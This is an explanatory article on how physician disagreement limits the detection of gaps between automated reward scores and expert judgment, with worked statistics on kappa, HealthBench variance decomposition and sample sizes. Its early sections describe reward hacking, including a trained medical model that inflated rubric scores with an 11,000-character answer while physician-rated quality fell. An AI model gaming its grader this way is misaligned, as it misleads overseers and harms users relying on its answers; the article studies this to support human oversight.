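# How rater disagreement limits the measurement of gaps between a proxy reward and expert judgment

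## What is a proxy–gold gap, and why do human ratings measure it?

A proxy–gold gap is the difference between the average score that an automated grader gives to an AI system's outputs and the average score that qualified people would give to the same outputs. It arises because developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small models for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, or about 307,000 answers in a single run. No panel of experts can read that many, so software scores the answers and experts read a sample.

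A company training a model to answer medical questions might have an automated grader score every answer during training and occasionally have a few physicians read some of the answers themselves. Companies do bring in physicians for such work; OpenAI developed its ChatGPT Health service with 260 of them, according to *Why ChatGPT Health worries — and excites — physicians* from Becker's Physician Leadership.

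The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *checkpoint* is a version of it saved during training. The *proxy* is the automated score, which can come from a reward model (a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer), a suite of tests, or a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. The proxy stands in for the *gold judgment*, here the average verdict of a defined population of physicians. If 70% of those physicians would accept an answer, its gold judgment is 0.7. Nobody observes that number directly, and the company has only a *spot check*, the verdicts of a few physicians on a small sample of answers.

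Suppose that at an early checkpoint the grader passes 70% of the answers while the physicians would pass 64%. The gap is 6 points. At a later checkpoint the grader passes 82% and the physicians would pass 65%, so the gap is 17 points. The change in the gap from one checkpoint to the other, 11 points, is the *drift*. In symbols, with P for the average proxy score and G for the average gold judgment:

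gap = P − G

drift = (P − G at the later checkpoint) − (P − G at the earlier checkpoint)

Subtracting one score from the other only makes sense if both are on the same scale. Pass rates already are, but reward model scores have no natural zero. Wang and colleagues therefore rescale every reward model against the same reference set of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averages zero. This makes the gap zero at the start, so any later gap in their curves is a change from that starting point.

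A gap can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the answer with the highest proxy score cannot systematically lower true quality. A grader that scores every answer six points too high therefore still works as a training signal. A gap that changes during training is more worrying, because it means that the grader's error depends on something that training has changed. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) decline to interpret the size of the gap in their own experiments and look only at whether the proxy and gold curves diverge, because a fixed bias can shift a curve without changing its shape. They concede that this test fails if the gold judge's errors also change as the policy changes.

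### Why the proxy score can rise without the gold judgment

Training favours answers with high proxy scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the grader overrates it. Gao and colleagues model the simplest case as proxy = X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. Gold score still rises in this model, only more slowly than proxy score, so this kind of noise can explain a gap between them but not a fall in gold score.

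The gold score falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may score length itself, and training the policy then makes answers longer past the point where length helps.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example of this gap. Its grader checks each criterion of a medical rubric separately and adds up the points, so a reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as a correct decision about how urgent the case is, and is far easier to produce. After training on this reward, a small model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required the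 referral not to be lost in verbose text. Across the benchmark, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate physician-written criteria, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied the physicians' criteria.

A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained medical models against a weak and a strong automated grader and compared both graders with a panel of three leading language models. Among the criteria that a grader had newly begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even with the strong grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred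 the untrained model on 78.4%. The strong grader applied the rubric more or less correctly, but the rubric omitted qualities such as conciseness and factual accuracy, or gave them little weight.

In the runs of Wang and colleagues, the gold score levelled off rather than falling, and between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gold gain (this fraction is the drift divided by the proxy gain). Yang and colleagues found that the gold pass rate on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy rose to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. Their gold judge was a language model that cost 20 times as much per word as the proxy, which made it too expensive to use at every step. The pattern also appears when fixed correct answers replace the gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model lost 43 percentage points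 of accuracy on 320 held-out questions over a training run in which its proxy reward rose.

### The 2022 demonstration and its consistent labels

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to map this curve systematically for reward models. They wanted to know how gold quality changes as training optimizes harder against the proxy. Measuring this with human labels would have been expensive, because the effects were small enough to require a great many labels and fitting a curve meant repeating the measurement at many points.

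So they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The second method generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold model scored the results throughout.

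Gold scores rose at first and later fell, while proxy scores kept going up. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The constant α describes how much gold the early movement buys, and β how quickly the return decays. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). One value of α fitted all proxy sizes and β shrank as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could take more optimization before quality turned down. For best-of-n the form was R(d) = d (α − βd). The team had proposed it on data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

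The curves are clean largely because of the gold standard. The 6-billion-parameter model labels a pair of answers the same way every time, marking the one with the higher gold score as better even when the scores almost tie. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing labels at random instead, which is closer to how people behave on close calls, but the results were noisier, so they kept the deterministic labels. They say the main limitation of their design is that it cannot capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

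It also leaves out the disagreement found in real ratings. Two physicians can give opposite verdicts on the same answer, and one physician can give a different verdict a week later. In the 2022 design, the gold readings at each checkpoint have no error of this kind and are so easy to obtain that the team could take as many as it liked. The study shows that a gap opens, but its design cannot show whether a company with a handful of physicians would have noticed it.

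### What a learned gold evaluator can and cannot replace

Researchers still use language models or reward models as gold, including Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives an unusually explicit account of its gold evaluator. The paper studies creative writing, where no program can check an answer. The evaluator is a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the evaluator matched the vote-derived label 79% of the time.

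They say that this figure establishes agreement with the votes on the original stories, "not human agreement on policy-generated outputs after optimization". The evaluator was trained on stories that people wrote, but it then rates stories from a policy trained towards what a smaller grader rewards. No people rated those later stories. In one run that the evaluator rated highly, 94% of the outputs at the best checkpoint began with the same line.

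A learned gold evaluator is in effect a second proxy. It is better than the proxy used in training, but it has its own gap from human judgment. For the medical model, only physicians' verdicts on the policy's current answers can measure that gap, because the physicians' judgment is the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, likewise concludes that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the final system needs evaluation with held-out human judgments.

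### Correction depends on seeing the gap

None of this would matter much if developers could keep repairing the proxy. The claim at stake is that a proxy need not diverge far if people check and correct it often enough. The company would pause training at intervals, send physicians a sample to check, retrain the grader on their verdicts, and then resume training.

Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh proxy in each, would raise the final gold score by β d log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, and the loss to independent noise remains. Wang and colleagues later found that frequent mild audits beat rare severe ones, but *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*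 (2026) notes that the problems persist when developers retrain in rounds.

But the audits by Wang and colleagues take the gold score directly from their gold models. The company in the example has no gold model, so it has to estimate the gap from a small sample, and it can correct the gap only if someone detects it.

Raychev and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they checked their main result, which favoured one method of training the grader over another. They gave a different language model 80 pairs of stories, one from each method, and asked which story in each pair was better. The favoured method's story won in 42 pairs (52.5%).

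The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample average and the true average due to random sampling. For a win rate p in n independent comparisons, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near one half and n = 80, that gives √(0.25/80) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. About 95% of sample averages fall within two standard errors of the true average. The interval that Raychev and colleagues report runs from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the favoured method could be worse or considerably better, and they call the check inconclusive. Halving the standard error would take four times as many comparisons.

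*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real difference. With 80 comparisons and the usual 5% test, researchers can rule out a tie only if the observed win rate reaches about 61%. If the true rate were 55%, a study of that size would detect the difference roughly one time in seven. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take about 780 comparisons.

The same arithmetic holds when physicians judge 80 medical answers, as long as each verdict is an independent draw. If one strict physician judges all 80, that strictness biases every verdict in the same direction, and the formula does not show this bias.

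## How much do expert raters disagree about AI outputs?

Differences in strictness are only one reason physicians disagree about AI answers. The largest public record of this disagreement comes from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published to evaluate medical AI. Physicians judged whether AI answers met certain criteria, and in 22.5% of cases they were not unanimous. Whether that is a lot depends on how one measures agreement and what caused the disagreement.

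### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose physicians A and B judge the same 200 answers, and each of them passes 154 (77%):

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 131 | 23 | 154 |
| A fails | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Total | 154 | 46 | 200 |

They agree on 131 + 23 = 154 answers, so their percent agreement is also 77%. But two physicians who each passed 77% of answers at random, without reading them, would still agree on 64.6% of them. Both would pass 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3% of the answers, and both would fail 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3%.

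*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the formula

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.770 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.35.

The value is low because the two physicians often disagree about which answers fail. B fails only half of the 46 answers that A fails. The 77% agreement comes mostly from answers that both physicians pass, but for a company looking for bad answers that its automated grader has passed, the verdicts that matter are the failures.

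Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If A and B each passed half the answers and still agreed on 77%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.54. When nearly every output gets the same verdict, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated legal text written by language models on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the quality rated, but most scores were identical. The paper calls kappa unstable under those conditions and instead uses Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and never fell below 0.93. For the 200 answers in the table, the simplest version of Gwet's coefficient would be 0.64, while kappa is 0.35. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and what share of outputs passed.

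Medical benchmarks often report a third measure, *macro-F1*, which is the average of a score for passes and a score for failures. The score for each verdict is twice the number of outputs on which both raters gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. In the table, this is 262/308 = 0.85 for passes and 46/92 = 0.50 for failures, so macro-F1 is 0.675. When both raters pass the same share of outputs, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one, so studies that report only one of the two measures can still be compared.

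### Leniency, pattern and occasion noise

None of these measures shows why raters disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three sources in their 2021 book *Noise*.

*Leniency noise*, also called level noise, is the difference in how strict raters are overall. If A passes 60% of a large set of answers and B passes 75% of the same set, the difference is leniency. *Pattern noise* is a rater's particular reaction to a particular output. A physician who once missed a case of meningitis might fail an answer about a child's headache that most colleagues would pass, even if the physician is no stricter than they are overall. *Occasion noise* is a rater's inconsistency with themselves, as when a physician passes an answer on Monday and fails the same answer on Friday.

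Leniency is the easiest to estimate, because it appears in a rater's average over many comparable outputs. Pattern and occasion noise can't be told apart when each physician sees each answer only once. If A fails an answer that B passes, A may have a lasting objection to it or may have been in a bad mood. Separating the two requires showing the same physician the same answer again. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that evaluations generally need repeated trials to distinguish an interaction between two factors from leftover noise.

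### The HealthBench decomposition

HealthBench's developers attributed physician disagreement to many things, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in specialty and risk tolerance, but did not work out how much each contributed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to do so in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, using 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one conversation, one AI answer and one of 34 general criteria, and the verdict is whether the answer meets the criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time.

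With that pass rate, a 22.5% split rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, almost the same as in the worked example. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians on 3,000 randomly drawn, physician-graded HealthBench examples. That also converts to a kappa of about 0.36. GPT-4.1 reached 0.707 against the physicians, so it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another.

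Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in verdicts comes from. If one codes "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a variance of about 0.18. They fitted a linear mixed model, which divides that variance among named sources and leaves the rest as a residual. Their model has a term for the physician and a term for the criterion:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's difficulty + residual

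The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and the residual for the remaining 81.8%.

Differences in leniency explain little of the disagreement between individual physicians. They account for 2.4% of the variance, and removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But these differences can still shift the pass rate noticeably in a spot check where one physician reads every answer. The variance due to physicians is 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 6.6 percentage points fewer answers. In the example of the medical company, the whole gap at the early checkpoint was 6 points.

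The criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passes but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the statistical model. Across the benchmark's seven groups of criteria, the disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking context. Dropping a few bad criteria would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. But all 34 criteria are of the same general kind, so these data cannot show whether a much more specific type of criterion would produce less disagreement.

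Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases split physicians. They compared 26 medical specialties and found no significant difference between any two. A model using the length and wording of the answer and criterion did slightly better than guessing, and models using numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing. A company therefore has no easy way to identify controversial answers in advance and send only those to extra physicians.

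### How much of the residual is disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the case, so the residual must also contain some real differences between answers, such as one recommending emergency care and another omitting it. If physicians agreed on every case and half the answers met each criterion, the physician and the criterion would explain none of the variance, and the residual would be 100% even though nobody disagreed.

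The split rate gives a more direct estimate. Suppose a share p of physicians would accept an answer. A single physician's verdict has variance p(1 − p), and two random physicians disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance within a case is therefore half the probability that two physicians disagree. Averaged over HealthBench, this is 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125, or 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. The 22.5% counts any split among up to five graders. The share of disagreeing pairs is about 22.0%, and using it instead lowers the estimate to 61%.

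Within-case variance includes leniency, because a strict and a generous physician may split over the same answer. Subtracting the 0.0043 for leniency leaves 0.108 for pattern and occasion noise. The residual was 0.148, so about 0.040 of it must be real differences between answers:

| Source of variance in HealthBench verdicts | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
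| Criteria that are easier or harder to meet | 0.029 | 16% |
| Other differences between answers | 0.040 | 22% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 0.108 | 60% |

So about a quarter of the published residual is not disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas's main conclusion still holds, because pattern and occasion noise still make up the largest part of the variance and leniency makes up a very small part.

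The estimate for criteria is less certain than the others. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to read each criterion in their own way, the criterion's share fell by half while the residual stayed the same. Around 8% of the variance would then come from physicians interpreting the criteria differently, which is a form of pattern noise. A correspondingly larger part of the residual would be real differences between answers. The 62% for overall disagreement would not change, because it comes from counting splits.

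Nobody can divide the 60% into pattern and occasion noise with these data, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might be 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which pathologists who reexamined a breast biopsy with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. But atypia is unusually hard to diagnose. In another biopsy study that they cite, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of all cases but in only 48% of those with atypia. The 53% may therefore be a poor guide to how consistently a physician checks an AI answer against a written criterion. Researchers could measure that consistency with fairly little effort by adding some answers a physician has already graded to that physician's next batch.

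A second limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Pairs are enough to estimate the average amount of disagreement, but they reveal little about any one case. Two physicians will split half the time on an answer that divides physicians evenly, and 18% of the time on an answer that 90% of physicians would accept. The data therefore do not show how often a split means that the profession is divided and how often it means that one physician holds an unusual view or made a mistake.

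### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians mostly agree about answers that are clearly good or clearly bad. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by its average pass rate and found that disagreement rose and then fell as quality increased. Physicians disagreed in 38.5% of cases in the lowest-quality group, where the pass rate was below 50%, but in 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%.

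Part of this is arithmetic, because the same verdicts determine both the pass rate and the disagreement, and a pass rate near one half leaves more room for disagreement than one near 100%. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a leave-one-out measure of quality, so that a verdict did not help predict itself. The variation explained dropped from 8.3% to 3.0%, a much smaller but still clear effect. They note that some of the circularity may remain.

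The other factor they identified is missing information in the user's question. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already sorted the questions into three categories through a separate group process. Some questions contained uncertainty that more information could reduce, caused by missing context or ambiguous phrasing, for example. Others contained only uncertainty that medicine has not resolved, and the rest contained no notable uncertainty.

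| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the number of splits divided by the number of unanimous cases. These odds are 28.0 / 72.0 = 0.39 for questions with missing information and 13.2 / 86.8 = 0.15 for questions without uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.55. Medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, although the interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

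This result is surprising because one might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. It is possibly because they were judging answers rather than treating patients. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer should mention both. But when a question about a drug dose leaves out the patient's age, one physician may imagine a healthy adult and another a frail one, and they may judge the same answer differently.

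Borgohain and Mariathas describe the effect as small because the three categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect might be larger than this percentage makes it look. Raters split on about 19% of these 8,526 cases. If clearing up the missing information lowered the third category's split rate to that of the other two, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, removing nearly a third of the splits.

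Nobody has tested whether filling in the missing information would reduce disagreement. The raw percentages alone reproduce the published odds ratios, so the comparison evidently does not adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. Questions with missing information may have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer asks for the right context, and the context-seeking group did have the highest disagreement rate. Real users also leave things out, so a company that spot-checked its model on questions with the missing details added would measure the gap for a different set of users. It could instead tell its physicians what a good answer should do when the question is incomplete.

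### Agreement in other expert work

Four other studies from 2025 and 2026, two of them medical, give context for the HealthBench figures. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of physicians who graded answers to Chinese clinical cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three physicians who graded answers about laboratory reports. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared documents and other work products made by AI models with those made by people. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI-written proofs.

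| Study | What the experts judged | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does a medical answer meet a general criterion? | Share of cases with no split | 77.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Does a medical answer meet a criterion written for the case? | Macro-F1 between two groups | 0.772 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Does a medical answer meet a narrow criterion tied to a source text? | Kappa between one physician and a reference from two others | 0.810 |
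| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two work products is better, or is it a tie? | Average closeness of two verdicts, with ties halfway | 70.8% |
| *IMProofBench* | How far does a proof get, from 0 to 3? | Share of identical scores | 56.2% |

Each row uses a different measure, so the last column does not rank the fields, but some of the figures can be converted. In the ClinConsensus study, a group of 90 physicians and a group of 45 made 82,500 matched decisions on answers from 11 models. One group marked 51.0% of the criteria as met and the other 54.3%. At those rates, a macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54 and a percent agreement of about 77%.

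HealthBench physicians also agree about 77% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.36. The kappas differ because Zheng and colleagues dropped cases on which the models they tried had met more than half of the criteria, and the remaining verdicts divide almost evenly between met and not met. An even division lowers chance agreement, so the same number of disagreements produces a higher kappa. The two kappas therefore don't show that the Chinese physicians disagreed less. Both groups also included physicians who worked as checkers, so the labels may be somewhat cleaner than first verdicts.

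The physicians in the study by Zhao and colleagues seem to have disagreed less. They made 1,296 judgments on answers from one model, and each physician matched the reference 92.3% of the time on average. The criteria were narrow, and each medical claim in them came with the passage of text that supported it. This suggests that specific criteria can reduce disagreement, which the HealthBench decomposition could not test. But the 92.3% slightly overstates how often two physicians would agree, because each physician was compared with the joint verdict of two colleagues, with a fourth settling their disagreements, which is less noisy than one colleague's verdict. Narrow criteria also helped less where the physicians had to exercise clinical judgment. Agreement was much lower on criteria about applying evidence to the patient, where individual physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

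GDPval reports average agreement of 70.8% between experts, but this figure includes partial credit for ties. Experts compared an AI model's work with a human professional's, and a preference for the AI scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0. Agreement between two experts is one minus the difference between their scores, so an expert who calls a tie half agrees with one who prefers the AI. The average therefore means that experts gave identical verdicts between 41.6% and 70.8% of the time. The rate would be 41.6% if every disagreement involved a tie, and 70.8% if every disagreement were between opposite preferences.

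Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct for chance because they consider kappa and similar statistics less directly applicable to ordered scores. But weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores by giving partial credit for near misses. If verdicts favored the AI and the human equally often, two experts guessing at random would reach 50% agreement with no ties and about 56% if a third of all verdicts were ties. The chance-corrected agreement would then be between 0.34 and 0.42, and lower if one side won more often. This is close to the figure for HealthBench, even though the experts had years of experience in the relevant occupation and averaged over an hour per comparison.

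In mathematics, agreement depended heavily on what graders were asked to judge. *IMProofBench* compared 144 pairs of judgments on 43 research-level problems. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Their overall scores were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. Some disagreements arose because the second grader did not know that a theorem cited by the AI existed, and marked the proof wrong. According to the paper, such errors should be rarer in its actual grading, because the graders who had set the problems knew their subfields better. As with the incomplete medical questions, these disagreements came from missing information, and the graders' standards may not have differed at all.

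Studies in law show how much agreement between graders can depend on the grading method, although part of the evidence comes from grading students. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 means that all variation in grades comes from the essays. In a German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 exam scripts with a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. By contrast, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 among lawyers who scored legal reasoning against a detailed tree of issues. The tasks differ too much to attribute all of the improvement to the rubric, and Nagl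 cites studies in which graders with a shared rubric still differed in strictness and read the same criteria differently.

Agreement also varies with the AI model that produced the outputs. In GDPval, it was highest for the less capable models, whose work experts could more easily tell apart from a professional's. In ClinConsensus, agreement measured by macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. The lower agreement came largely from answers that were broadly plausible but left a crucial detail implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. GPT-5.2 had both the highest benchmark score and the second-highest agreement, so capability does not explain these results. Different physicians graded different models, so some of the variation may come from the raters.

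This means the disagreement rate in a company's spot checks can change during training. If a model learns to replace obviously bad answers with plausible but incomplete ones, the company's physicians may disagree more often at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one. A disagreement rate from HealthBench, or from the company's own first spot check, is therefore only a rough guide to how noisy the next spot check will be.

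## How small a gap can a given number of ratings detect?

Rater errors make two checkpoints look more alike than they are. To see by how much, suppose for now that every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that a physician judges it wrongly with probability e in either case, independently of every other verdict. If a share T of the answers is acceptable, physicians pass most of that share and a few of the rest:

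observed pass rate = (1 − e)T + e(1 − T) = e + (1 − 2e)T

With e = 10%, a true pass rate of 60% appears as 58% and a true pass rate of 40% appears as 42%, so a 20-point fall appears as 16 points. The observed difference is always (1 − 2e) times the true one, because the constant term e cancels in the subtraction.

Nobody observes e directly, but under these assumptions it follows from the disagreement rate d. Two physicians disagree about an answer when exactly one of them is wrong, so d = 2e(1 − e). Squaring the shrinkage factor gives

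(1 − 2e)² = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = 1 − 2d

At the HealthBench disagreement rate of d = 22.5%, 1 − 2d is 0.55 and the shrinkage factor is √0.55 = 0.742. Each physician would then be wrong about 12.9% of the time, and a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.4 points.

Changes in the true pass rate appear smaller in the physicians' ratings, but changes in the proxy's pass rate do not shrink, so the measured drift can be too high or too low. If the proxy's pass rate and the true pass rate both rise by 12 points, there is no drift, but the physicians' pass rate rises by only 8.9 points, so the company measures a drift of 3.1 points. If the proxy's pass rate rises by 12 points while the true rate falls by 12, the company measures a drift of 20.9 points instead of 24. Dividing the change in the physicians' pass rate by 0.742 corrects both cases on average, but it also makes the random error in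 that change 35% larger.

### From standard error to minimum detectable gap

The grader scores hundreds of thousands of answers during training, so its average has almost no sampling error. Nearly all the uncertainty about drift comes from the physicians' pass rates at the two checkpoints. With n different outputs from each checkpoint, one rating per output and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

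√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For n = 400, the standard error is 3.54 percentage points. A test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For a study to pass that threshold in 80% of repetitions, the expected difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies the same rule to check which gaps on public leaderboards are large enough to trust.

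With perfect verdicts, the minimum detectable gap is 2.80 × 3.54 = 9.9 points. Rater errors don't change the standard error here, because a pass rate near 50% has the same variance whether or not the verdicts are right. But they shrink the observed difference to 0.742 times the true one, which raises the minimum detectable gap to 9.9 / 0.742 = 13.4 points. Since the standard error falls with the square root of n, getting back to 9.9 points takes 1/(1 − 2e)² = 1/(1 − 2d) times as many ratings, or 1.82 times as many at d = 22.5%.

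In the medical company's case, the gold pass rate went from 64% to 65% and the drift was 11 points. Suppose these gold rates are the shares of truly acceptable answers. The company would then detect the drift about 90% of the time with 400 perfect verdicts per checkpoint, but about 66% of the time if the verdicts came from ordinary physicians and it corrected for shrinkage.

A study can still detect a gap below the minimum. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes smaller effects as "more often missed than found", but this is true only below about 70% of the minimum, where power is less than one half. In the 400-output study with noisy verdicts, that threshold is a true change of 9.3 points. A true change of 5 points would reach significance only 18% of the time. When it did, the corrected estimate would be at least 9.3 points, almost twice the true change, because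 smaller estimates would not be significant.

The required number of ratings grows quickly as the gap of interest shrinks:

| True difference | Half of outputs acceptable: perfect verdicts | Half acceptable: d = 22.5% | 90% acceptable: perfect verdicts | 90% acceptable: d = 22.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 710 | 140 | 460 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,850 | 570 | 1,850 |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 17,840 | 3,530 | 11,560 |

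The figures are numbers of outputs per checkpoint, with each output rated once, and the percentages of acceptable outputs are averages over the two checkpoints. To detect a 2-point difference near 50%, the company would need about 35,700 verdicts for one comparison, while the whole HealthBench analysis of physician disagreement had 60,896.

The company also has to guess d before it starts. Across HealthBench's groups of criteria, d ranged from 19.2% to 30.0%, so the smallest detectable gap with 400 outputs ranges from 12.6 to 15.7 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the required sample size from a pilot study and then adding a margin.

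Frequent checks raise the minimum further. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. If the company tests each at 0.5% to reduce this risk, its minimum rises from 13.4 to 17.4 points. Kotawala reports that a method that lets people check the results at any time and stop when they like roughly doubles the threshold for significance.

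Measuring the gap at one checkpoint is easier than measuring drift, because only one sample of ratings contributes error. Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, compared a language model with experts who had coded 677 case notes from a homelessness charity. The model put 6.7 percentage points more of the notes in the "no progress" category than the experts did (interval 4.2 to 9.3). After fine-tuning on expert labels, the difference was −0.9 points (interval −2.8 to 0.7). A comparison with an interval that narrow can reliably detect a gap of about 2.5 points, but it could easily have missed a smaller remaining bias.

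Chae and colleagues sampled notes by stratum, which made their interval for the experts' "no progress" rate about half as wide as a simple random sample of 677 would have given. But they treated the experts' codes as correct, so their intervals don't account for any errors the experts made.

### Why the penalty grows when most outputs pass

The table shows that a policy with mostly acceptable outputs needs fewer ratings, but noise multiplies the number needed by a larger factor. The factor is 1.8 when half the outputs are acceptable and 3.3 when 90% are.

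The variance of a single verdict has two parts:

variance = (1 − 2d)T(1 − T) + d/2

The first part comes from real differences between answers and the second from rater error. When half the answers are acceptable, the differences contribute 0.1375 and the errors 0.1125. When 90% are acceptable, the differences contribute only 0.0495 while the errors still contribute 0.1125, so most of the variation in verdicts comes from rater error.

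When raters have the same overall pass rate, Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from differences between the answers, and a company needs 1/κ times as many ratings as it would with perfect verdicts. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise says that kappa acts as a reliability coefficient for raters. At HealthBench's kappa of about 0.36, the company needs nearly three times as many ratings.

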